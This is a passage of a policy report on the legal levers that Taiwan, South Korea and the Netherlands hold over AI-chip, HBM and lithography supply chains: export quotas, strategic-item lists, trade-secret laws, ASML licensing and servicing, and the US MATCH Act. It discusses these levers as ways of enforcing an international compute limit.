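- Article 16 lets the trade administration set export quotas to carry out an agreement. A company with a quota must not evade inspections or fail to keep the required production records.

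The quota power is more promising because it would let Taiwan cap the quantity of AI chips it exports without treating any customer as a threat. The ministry would write the rules for allocating the quota and could perhaps give each chip designer a yearly amount of TPP. The maximum fine for breaking quota rules is only NT$300,000 (about $9,250), but the administration can also take back a company's quota or suspend its exports for three to six months.

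Even if the ministry set an export quota, the Act would not let it order a plant to make fewer chips. TSMC could still store AI dies in Taiwan or sell them to a data centre on the island.

In 2025 Taiwan briefly tried to restrict chip exports to a country other than China or Russia. The ministry announced in September that 47 products, including chips and memory, would need approval before being shipped to South Africa (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute* (2025)). South Africa had downgraded and renamed Taiwan's representative offices, and Taipei blamed pressure from Beijing. Taiwan's government reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said shortly afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would need to respond if others harmed its interests.

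This episode suggests that Taiwan can restrict exports easily under its law but would face strong political obstacles. The ministry could impose the control with a public notice, but the government was unwilling to maintain it even against a minor customer. Restricting sales to the United States would be far harder, since Taiwan depends on it for arms as well as trade. An agreement that the United States supported would remove much of that difficulty and let Taiwan present a refusal to export as an obligation shared with other countries rather than an attempt at coercion.

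### Control over TSMC's manufacturing technology

Other Taiwanese laws protect the technology inside TSMC's plants. The National Security Act, as amended in 2022, makes it a crime to steal trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for a foreign country or for China. The penalty in the most serious cases is 5 to 12 years in prison, far more than for illegal exports. The government's list of these technologies includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, so it covers every process TSMC uses for leading AI chips.

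Prosecutors used this law after TSMC found that employees had leaked information about its 2-nanometre process. In April 2026 a court sentenced the main defendant, an engineer who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison. In November 2025 prosecutors also raided the homes of a former TSMC executive whom they suspected of passing secrets to Intel. Both companies are from friendly countries and do a lot of business with Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwan's government is evidently willing to confront friends to protect TSMC's secrets, though it has been reluctant to confront them over what TSMC sells.

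The government also influences where TSMC can use its newest processes. Large investments abroad need official approval, and officials have described a policy called N-2, under which TSMC's plants abroad should be two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. This policy does not keep AI chip production in Taiwan, because AI chips often use a slightly older process, and TSMC already makes dies for Nvidia in Arizona. But the approval requirement could help enforce a production quota, because the ministry could refuse the investment if TSMC tried to avoid the quota by building more plants abroad. The ministry could not close existing plants there.

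The secrecy laws could make inspections harder, because an employee who showed core technology to an inspector without authorisation could go to prison. Taiwan's government would have to define in law what inspectors may see and record.

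## South Korea's powers over Samsung and SK Hynix

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also has the largest foundry business after TSMC. The South Korean government could limit the production of AI chips in other countries, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, by restricting memory exports. South Korean trade law lets the government cap export quantities under a treaty. But the US government has made the most important recent decisions about where the two companies can expand and which customers they can supply.

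### High-bandwidth memory as a point of control

SK Hynix's lead over Samsung in HBM revenue shrank from 37 percentage points to 17 between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The bank UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will supply 41% of HBM, measured by memory capacity, and SK Hynix 39%, which would give them about 80% of the market together. Micron could continue to supply most of the rest if Seoul restricted only HBM.

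The memory also goes to very few buyers. Korean officials said in December 2024 that most of SK Hynix's HBM went to Nvidia (Chiang and Chen, *South Korea downplays the impact of US' HBM export control*). Buyers test each new generation with their own processors before accepting it. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce reported that SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its newest HBM, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. A memory maker therefore probably knows which processor its newest stacks are for. Sophgo could order dies from TSMC as an obscure customer, but a similar company would find it harder to get the latest HBM without attracting attention.

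HBM is also easier to control through export limits than logic dies are. TSMC can make and package a die without it leaving Taiwan, but most Korean HBM has to go abroad to be packaged with a processor. A limit on HBM exports would therefore work almost like a limit on production. Designers could avoid it by using other kinds of memory, but their chips would be slower at tasks that depend on memory speed.

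South Korea's export statistics already give outsiders a rough idea of HBM output. Bernstein based its estimates on HBM exports from the province where Samsung packages the memory and the two provinces where SK Hynix makes it. The figures are less useful for identifying the final customers. In September 2026, for example, 22% of HBM exports went to Malaysia, where the memory probably went into packages or servers for buyers elsewhere.

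### The Foreign Trade Act

South Korea controls exports mainly through its *Foreign Trade Act*, which has the same English name as Taiwan's. An English text from 2016 sets out the basic system, but the National Assembly has since amended the Act. The trade and industry minister publishes a list of "strategic items", the goods and technologies that need an export permit for reasons of international peace or national security. Exporters must keep permit records for five years, and officials can halt a shipment while they check whether it is legal.

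The 2016 text required the list to follow the principles of the international export control groups, such as Wassenaar. A 2024 amendment also allows listings based on "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", as Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change* reports. In July 2024 the government created a legal basis for controls independent of any international group. It had not used this power by August 2025, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Sanctions 2025* (2025). The government could probably use one of these two routes to list AI chips and HBM without waiting for Russia's consent in Wassenaar.

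When an exporter asks, the Trade Security Management Institute, a public body, decides whether a product is on the list. Exporters can also classify their own goods online, according to the institute's March 2026 manual. This should work fairly well for memory, because SK Hynix and Samsung design their own HBM and know exactly how fast it is. But for chips that Samsung's foundry makes to another company's design, Samsung, like TSMC, may have to rely on the customer's figures.

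The Act's catch-all control covers unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Its warning signs include a buyer who withholds information about the end use, an unusual shipping route and a transport company listed as the final recipient. The government has greatly expanded this control for Russia, raising the number of items that need a permit from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026. Many of them, such as construction machinery and batteries, have ordinary civilian uses.

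Exporting a strategic item without a permit can lead to up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. If the purpose is weapons proliferation, the maximums are seven years and five times the value. Officials can also ban the exporter from trading in strategic items for up to three years. If HBM were on the list of strategic items, an illegal shipment worth $100 million could bring a fine of up to $300 million. Taiwan's maximum fine is about $92,500, however large the shipment.

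South Korean courts rarely seem to come near these limits. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), a review by another Korean law firm, found that courts often impose fines or suspended sentences even in large cases. In one 2022 case, a court fined a company 20 million won (about $15,000) for exporting military parachutes without permits and gave an individual defendant a suspended sentence.

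The customs service has become more active. In the first five months of 2026, it detected trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won (about $580 million), more than in all of 2025, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). Illegal exports of strategic items made up 243 billion won of this.

### Export limits under a treaty

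The Foreign Trade Act also lets the minister restrict exports of designated goods to meet South Korea's treaty obligations, and limit their quantity, specifications and destinations. This power suits a compute limit better than the strategic items list does. A quantity limit would work as an export quota, while a limit on specifications could block exports of chips above a given TPP.

South Korea must have signed and promulgated the treaty under its constitution, so an informal understanding between governments might not be enough. The minister can also restrict exports to promote economic cooperation with trading partners, which is a looser condition. But under the Act, the government must restrict trade no more than a treaty's purpose requires, and a company could cite that principle if it thought a quota was too strict.

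The minister may also request data from companies to carry out a trade treaty. If a compute agreement counted as a trade treaty, Samsung and SK Hynix could have to report their HBM output. But officials may not pass on confidential business information without the company's consent. The government would need that consent, or a change in the law, before giving detailed figures to an international body.

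None of this lets the government order a plant to make less. The closest power is in a separate law on strategic industries. Chambers' *Korea implements new act on special measures for strengthening and protecting competitiveness* describes powers to supervise temporary supply adjustments for up to six months, including changes to logistics and facilities. These powers seem meant for shortages, so holding production below demand for years would probably need new legislation. Korean export permits would also not apply to chips that Samsung makes in Texas.

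### Whether HBM and AI chips are on the lists

South Korea's strategic items list largely follows the international groups' lists and does not seem to include HBM or AI processors as a class. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, urged Korean companies to supply HBM to the United States and its allies rather than to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. Three months later the United States imposed the existing control on HBM.

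That rule applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls* reported that Seoul responded by offering to help companies switch to exports that the rule still permits. One route for such exports is BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025), which is open to exporters that are based in the United States or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent and meet several other conditions.

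South Korea restricts transfers abroad of the technology for making advanced chips. The South Korean Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) lets the minister designate "national core technologies", whose disclosure abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The designations have long included manufacturing methods for advanced memory and logic chips. A company that developed such a technology with state research money needs the minister's approval to sell or transfer it abroad. A company that didn't use state research money must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can suspend or prohibit it if it would materially affect national security.

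The Act defines technology as methods and technical information, so it doesn't cover finished chips. SK Hynix can sell Nvidia a million HBM stacks without approval under this law, but it can't freely teach another company how to make them.

In January 2024 the government named HBM a "national strategic technology", which entitles companies to tax credits for research and development. Asia Business Daily's *Why Tax Credit Support for High Bandwidth Memory Is Significant* puts the credit at 40–50% of the relevant costs for smaller companies. Despite its name, the designation is not an export control and, if anything, encourages HBM production.

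The technology laws could obstruct foreign inspectors. Companies must restrict access to areas where they use national core technology. The Foreign Trade Act can treat disclosing listed technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside South Korea, so an engineer might need a permit to explain a process to an inspector. The National Assembly increased the penalties for leaks in December 2024, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. A compute agreement would therefore need a clear exemption for inspections.

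### The factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix both have large memory plants in China that depend on American machines and parts. The plants at the centre of the recent disputes make NAND flash, which stores data in phones and data centres, rather than HBM, but they are still the best example of how a government can limit a chipmaker's capacity.

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there. In 2023 it made the exemption indefinite by giving the plants "validated end user" status, which let suppliers ship to them without individual licences. In return, the companies had to meet security requirements and disclose certain information to the US government (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*).

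In August 2025 the Commerce Department called the exemption a loophole and announced that it would end on 31 December. BIS expected to process about 1,000 more permits a year for the Korean companies' plants. The change was a serious threat to the companies because chip plants need regular deliveries of spare parts, chemicals and other supplies.

Washington then replaced the exemption with annual licences that limit quantities. These licences allow certain equipment but not equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). That distinction may be hard to apply. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing their spending on existing Chinese lines through 2027. Samsung told Reuters in October that it was modernising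 its plant in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). It is unclear how much of this work needs American equipment or what Washington counts as an upgrade.

SK Hynix tested the limit on expansion when it sought to install American machines in an empty part of its Dalian plant. It wanted to use the extra revenue to help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two plants in New York State for about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seemed excited about the investment, but Kessler still opposed sending more American equipment to China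 for expansion. The company also needed a waiver from the Treasury, which was waiting for Commerce to decide.

By 4 December Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, and the licences for Dalian still had not arrived, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration. One of Reuters' sources said weaker NAND demand had also contributed. SK Hynix was separately negotiating a 2027 licence for the equipment it needs to keep the Dalian plant running.

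The US government therefore decided whether a Korean company could expand its own factory in a third country. The reports on Dalian describe no role for the South Korean government in the licensing decision, although foreign officials had earlier lobbied for the exemption. South Korean authorities did raise concerns about how a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange would affect SK Hynix's shareholders.

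The annual licences are also a working example of limiting production through equipment. A government that approves a plant's machines and parts every year can hold the plant's capacity roughly constant without ordering the company to make fewer chips. In the Dalian case, American officials resisted expansion even with a $45 billion investment at stake. Their aim was to restrain China, and no comparable American limit applies to the plants in South Korea that make HBM. The South Korean government could not easily copy this method because many of the most important machines come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

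### After the November 2026 rule

The United States also affected the Korean companies' business at home when it tightened the Foundry Due Diligence rule in November 2026. The change delayed some of Samsung's shipments to China and made approval as a packaging company less valuable, because fewer foreign designers can now use the packaging route.

이 notes that six of the 24 companies on the American packaging list are Korean. They are Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. The designers that used this route were mainly small and medium-sized companies without approved status. Korean-owned designers based in South Korea can still use it.

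The Korean trade press expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and the packaging companies, but apparently no one has published figures for lost orders. Losing smaller customers may hurt Samsung more than TSMC, because Samsung's foundry business is much smaller and has few large AI customers.

### What the companies check

Little is public about how Samsung and SK Hynix check their customers. Samsung's foundry has to follow the American rule, but outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly it examines a design or traces a customer's owners. No case like Sophgo's is publicly known at Samsung, which could mean that its checks are better or that nobody has found a failure.

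Even less is known about SK Hynix's checks. The company presumably knows Nvidia and its other large customers well, because it helps fit its memory to their processors, but it does not learn from this work where the finished processors go.

South Korean law gives some idea of what export checks Samsung and SK Hynix should be able to do. The government can certify a company as a "self-compliance trader" if the company can identify strategic items and analyse its importers and end users. A certified company handles some of the export checks itself and reports its exports to the ministry. The law firm BKL describes a proposed rule that would require exporters of strategic items to verify the identity of the purchaser, recipient and end user before applying for a permit, and would give exporters continuing duties after the sale. Such a rule would help enforce a compute limit, but it would apply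 to HBM only if Seoul put HBM on the list of strategic items.

### Seoul's caution about controls on China

South Korea has good commercial reasons to be careful, because its chipmakers have invested heavily in China and their plants there could lose value if Beijing retaliated or Washington withheld parts. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States puts substantial burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The Dalian case supports this, since Washington wanted SK Hynix to build in New York but would not approve the expansion meant to help pay for it. China's state-run Global Times has used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

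The companies also fear losing business to Chinese rivals. Yangtze Memory Technologies is competing harder in NAND memory, and TrendForce expects a global oversupply of NAND in 2027. If the Korean plants in China cannot modernise, Chinese customers may switch to local suppliers. The controls would then hurt South Korea without reducing China's supply. Park argues that Washington should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

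These arguments are much stronger for ordinary memory than for HBM. SK Hynix sells most of its HBM to Nvidia, so it had little Chinese business to lose when the American export control took effect. Samsung was more exposed, because China took about 20% of its HBM exports at the time, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Korean officials, however, described the Chinese sales as a small part of Samsung's HBM business, and the trade ministry expected the control to have only a limited effect on the country as a whole. Both companies' HBM revenue was growing quickly in 2026 despite the control.

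American controls also protect the Korean companies from some competition, because they make it harder for Chinese memory makers to buy advanced equipment. Since Korean companies already have to obey the American rule on HBM, they would probably lose few additional sales under a matching Korean rule. But China's government would hold South Korea more responsible for the policy, which may be the main reason not to adopt such a rule.

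A compute limit that applied to everyone would reverse this calculation. It would restrict sales to Nvidia, which buys much of SK Hynix's HBM, and could easily cost more than the HBM controls on China. Higher prices might offset part of the loss, since buyers would compete for a fixed supply of memory.

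## Dutch licensing of ASML's machines and their maintenance

Every advanced chipmaker depends on machines from ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, just as SK Hynix needed imported machines to expand its plant in China. Dutch export controls on ASML's machines apply to friendly countries outside the European Union as well as to China, so they cover deliveries to TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea. The best-known licence refusals all concern China. In 2026 the Dutch government's main dispute over the controls was with Washington, where Congress was considering a bill that would take some of the decisions away from the Netherlands.

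### The EU list and the Dutch list

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 governs exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. It gives governments three main ways to require a licence:

- Common list. Every EU country must license exports of the goods in the regulation's first annex. These include EUV machines and the most precise immersion DUV machines.
- Catch-all control. The EU version covers military use mainly in countries under an arms embargo, so equipment for a commercial chip plant in Taiwan would not normally qualify.
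- National list. Article 9 lets a government add goods of its own for reasons of public security or human rights.

In 2023, the Netherlands used Article 9 to require licences for chipmaking equipment through the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, 2023). The foreign trade minister justified the requirement mainly by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons, but also mentioned other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies. That wording is probably broad enough to cover a compute limit, although a court might want a more specific reason.

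The minister can quickly extend the Dutch list by regulation. An extension in September 2024 took effect the day after the gazette published it. The EU regulation also requires governments to consider their international commitments, including treaties, when they decide on a licence. A compute treaty would therefore give the Dutch government a legal reason to refuse a licence to export a listed machine to a friendly country.

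"Export" here means sending goods out of the EU's customs territory. ASML can deliver an EUV machine to Intel's plant in Ireland without an export licence, so a compute limit would need another rule to cover that sale. An EU-wide general licence covers most goods on the common list when they go to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan but not Taiwan or South Korea. A machine for TSMC's plant in Arizona may therefore need less approval than the same machine for TSMC in Taiwan.

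### Which machines need a licence

The Dutch list identifies immersion DUV machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature that the machine can print, which the regulation calculates as follows:

minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres, the result is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres, below the regulation's limit of 45. A "dry" machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres and needs no licence. The common list traditionally used a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.25, which gives 50 nanometres for the same immersion machine and would have left it uncontrolled.

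The other measurement is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one that it printed earlier. A smaller number means a more precise machine. The government has extended or moved the controls three times since 2023:

- The original regulation, in force from 1 September 2023, covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. These are ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.
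- Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, such as the older NXT:1970i and 1980i.
- Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection and measuring tools, more machines that deposit thin layers, and software that optimises the patterns for DUV lithography. It took effect on 1 April 2025.
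- Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) moved the most precise immersion machines from the Dutch list to the common list, after the European Commission had added them there. The 1.50–2.40 group stayed on the Dutch list.

The April 2025 extension also covers equipment that lets a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour. This comes unusually close to controlling production, because the government can refuse an upgrade that would help an existing plant make more chips.

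### What a licence can require

An exporter applies to Dutch customs for a licence and must name the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and an end-use statement. Before applying, a company can submit a trial application using a form from the Dutch tax and customs service, Belastingdienst.

The government expected only about 20 applications a year under the original regulation and five more after the 2024 extension. ASML sells more than a hundred immersion machines a year, so many licences presumably cover several shipments. Checking each machine against a production quota would give officials more work, but still far less than tracking millions of chips.

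The minister can attach conditions to a licence, mainly to make sure the goods arrive and the buyer uses them as declared. The minister can revoke the licence if the application was inaccurate, the exporter breaks the conditions, or national foreign and security policy warrants it.

These powers could help with inspections, because ASML's machines give the Netherlands the kind of leverage over TSMC that the United States had as the supplier of Taiwan's reactors. A licence might require the buyer to report its output or admit inspectors. The regulation doesn't rule out such conditions, but they would be much more ambitious than checking that a machine arrived safely. The Dutch government would probably want a treaty to support them, and Taiwan's agreement.

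### From EUV to immersion DUV

Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019 (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has never shipped one there (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick disputed this in June 2026, saying that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

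Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy. They can expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than one exposure allows. This costs more and yields fewer good chips, but it works well enough to make Huawei's Ascend processors. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably in use.

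The 2023 licence requirement came too late to stop the first part of this. ASML's licences let it keep shipping its newer immersion machines to China until the end of that year. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the government had partially revoked one of them, for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and that this affected a small number of Chinese customers. The Dutch government has therefore already withdrawn permission for sales it had approved. Advance notice also gave customers months to bring their orders forward.

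In October 2023 the United States began requiring American licences to ship ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i machines to certain advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took back the decision in September 2024 by extending its own licensing to these machines, with a control similar to the American one, and ASML then applied to it for licences instead.

### Why maintenance matters

A lithography machine needs maintenance throughout its life. Parts of the laser wear out, optical components degrade, and the stages that carry the wafer drift out of alignment. The drift is especially harmful when a chipmaker exposes each wafer several times, because each exposure must line up with the earlier ones. A machine that is a nanometre or two out of alignment may still run, but more of its chips will fail.

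ASML's engineers correct these problems with spare parts, software and detailed knowledge of the machine. Dutch export controls cover all three, as they apply to specially designed parts and to the software and technology needed for a machine's "use", which EU law defines to include maintenance and repair. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that ASML could export and maintain the older immersion machines without a licence until the Netherlands extended its controls in September 2024. The clearest gap is ordinary labour, because an engineer in China who fits a part that is already there may not be exporting anything, and EU controls on technical assistance mainly concern weapons.

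The government therefore keeps some power over a machine for years after delivery. This power matters most when a buyer has stockpiled machines. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them before about 2029. The same article reports that Chinese plants' yields would suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source for this figure, and the actual time would depend on each plant's stock of parts and the skill of its own engineers.

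The threat to end servicing also loses value once a government carries it out. Critics of a servicing ban point out that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. They would have a much stronger reason to try if ASML's engineers had left for good. TSMC would be in a similar position in principle, but it has worked closely with ASML for decades and would struggle to replace its EUV machines, which no other company has managed to build.

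### Disabling a machine remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML declined to comment.

It is not publicly known whether the function stops the machine outright or only prevents it from restarting, whether an owner could defeat it by disconnecting the machine from ASML's network, or whether ASML could repair the machine afterwards. It is also unclear whether ASML could do the same to the immersion machines in China. Some of what people call a "kill switch" may only be the withdrawal of software support, which would cause a machine to degrade slowly.

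Export law may not let the government order ASML to use such a function. Revoking a licence stops future shipments but doesn't switch off machines already delivered. The government would need a different power, perhaps the emergency law it used to give orders to the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

Remote disabling makes more sense as a last resort than as routine enforcement of a compute limit. It could stop a government that seized a plant from using it. But TSMC would be reluctant to buy machines that a foreign government could switch off in an ordinary dispute over quotas, and would look for ways to block the function.

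### What the MATCH Act would demand

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is an American bill from April 2026, with sponsors from both parties. It would press the Netherlands, Japan and other makers of chipmaking equipment to adopt strict controls on China. U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the version introduced there, sets out this timetable:

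1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese plants that it covers. They start negotiating with allied governments at once.
2. Within 150 days, they certify for each ally either that it has adopted the controls or that diplomacy has failed.
3. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's equipment itself.

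Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is already taking concrete steps. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the Dutch government would have until May 2027, or August with the extension.

The controls would cover all immersion DUV machines, including any that now need no Dutch licence, and governments would have to refuse licences as a matter of policy. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Existing plants in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

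The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) has the same 150-day period but would expire after five years. The House text has changed since April, and an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have agencies review which components give the United States and its allies the most control. It lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers as candidates. ASML makes its DUV light sources in San Diego, so the U.S. government could enforce the law without help from the Dutch government. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States could in theory also fine a company that ignored the rules, or seize its assets.

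### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters think the present controls leave China with the most useful machines. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. The bill would cut off all plants run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, according to the office of Senator Ricketts, a sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

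Covering whole companies is meant to address a weakness in controls on individual plants. A company can buy a machine for an older plant, where the rules are looser, and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to prevent such transfers. Their concern is reasonable because the same immersion machine can print both simple and advanced chips, and a plant's description on a licence application is a poor guide to what the plant will make in five years.

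Supporters also argue that controls should apply equally to American and allied companies. The United States has usually imposed controls first and waited for the Netherlands and Japan to follow, and American toolmakers could lose orders to foreign rivals in the meantime. John Moolenaar, who also pressed for action over TSMC's Huawei dies, told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, ASML's sales to China over the next few years are putting its long-term position at risk.

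### The Dutch response

The Dutch government mainly objects to the American claim of authority over Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that such measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June and argued afterwards that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go much too far (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government prefers to decide on licences case by case and is working with Brussels, because the US bill would affect the whole EU. It also expects the bill to harm European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

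ASML has a lot of money at stake. It earned €27 billion in China over the three years to 2025, between 26% and 36% of its revenue each year, and it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Its service business in China brings in about $1–1.5 billion a year.
- Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce total revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be €4.6–4.9 billion.
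- IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

Dassen's figure is too large for service revenue alone, so it probably includes lost sales of machines to Chinese customers. ASML could absorb even the highest estimate, since it reported record sales of €11.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026, when demand for AI chips was outpacing its expansion plans. Orders from other customers could also replace some of those lost. The lost revenue is a weaker objection than the loss of control over national policy.

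China could make compliance harder in other ways. Under rules it adopted in 2026, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. Beijing could also limit exports of raw materials. In July it denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

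Dutch critics also see a double standard, because Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. They have a point, since it is hard to argue that national security requires ASML to stop repairing old machines while an American company may sell China better processors than those machines can make.

### The bill's progress

Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, named the act as one of three chip bills headed for the Senate's version. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*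 (2026).

The biggest remaining obstacle seems to have gone on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed a group of chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. These are very probably the same three as in July. Congress had not passed the combined bill by 4 December, and its final wording could still be milder than the April text. Sjoerdsma's government is preparing in case it passes.

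If it does, the Dutch government will face much the same choice as in 2024. It can adopt the controls itself and keep the licensing decisions, since the bill lets the United States lift its own controls from an ally that has equivalent ones. Or it can refuse and leave those decisions to American officials. It would dislike both options, but adopting the controls would at least preserve its influence over individual cases.

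### Uses for a compute limit

Dutch licensing would be most useful for limiting how fast the industry can grow. Suppose foundries would otherwise increase their lithography capacity by 20% a year. If the Netherlands stopped all deliveries, capacity after three years would be 42% lower than it would have been (1 ÷ 1.2³ = 0.58).

But a limit on machines is not a limit on AI chips, because the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI dies. If AI dies took up a quarter of a foundry's advanced wafers, the foundry could in principle quadruple its AI output by switching the rest to AI dies, provided it could get enough memory and packaging. It would not need to buy any more machines, so the Dutch government would see no change in their number.

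Withholding maintenance works faster, over months rather than years, but is just as imprecise. If TSMC exceeded its quota to please Nvidia, a stop on spare parts would eventually hurt Apple's and AMD's orders too. It is also still slow compared with the violations these agreements are meant to prevent. Ten thousand H200s could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling for a new training run in about three days, while a plant might run for a year without ASML's engineers before production suffered. The threat is therefore much better suited to a dispute with a foundry or its government over several months of excess production than to a dispute with an AI developer.

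Dutch export licensing also has geographic gaps. ASML makes some parts in the United States, and sending one from there to a plant in Arizona is not an export from the EU. By refusing to license machines, the Netherlands could slow an expansion of chip production in the United States, but it would have less control over maintenance there.

The Netherlands has one advantage over Taiwan and South Korea. American export law can prohibit ASML from shipping machines, but it cannot compel the company to ship them. If the United States abandoned an agreement and wanted more chips, the Dutch government could still legally refuse to license new EUV machines for Taiwan. It would have to withstand American pressure while ASML, its most valuable company, depends on a factory in San Diego. The Netherlands has said no to the United States over how strictly to treat China, but it has not yet refused machines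 to a friendly country that the United States wanted to supply.

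## The Dutch government's order to Nexperia

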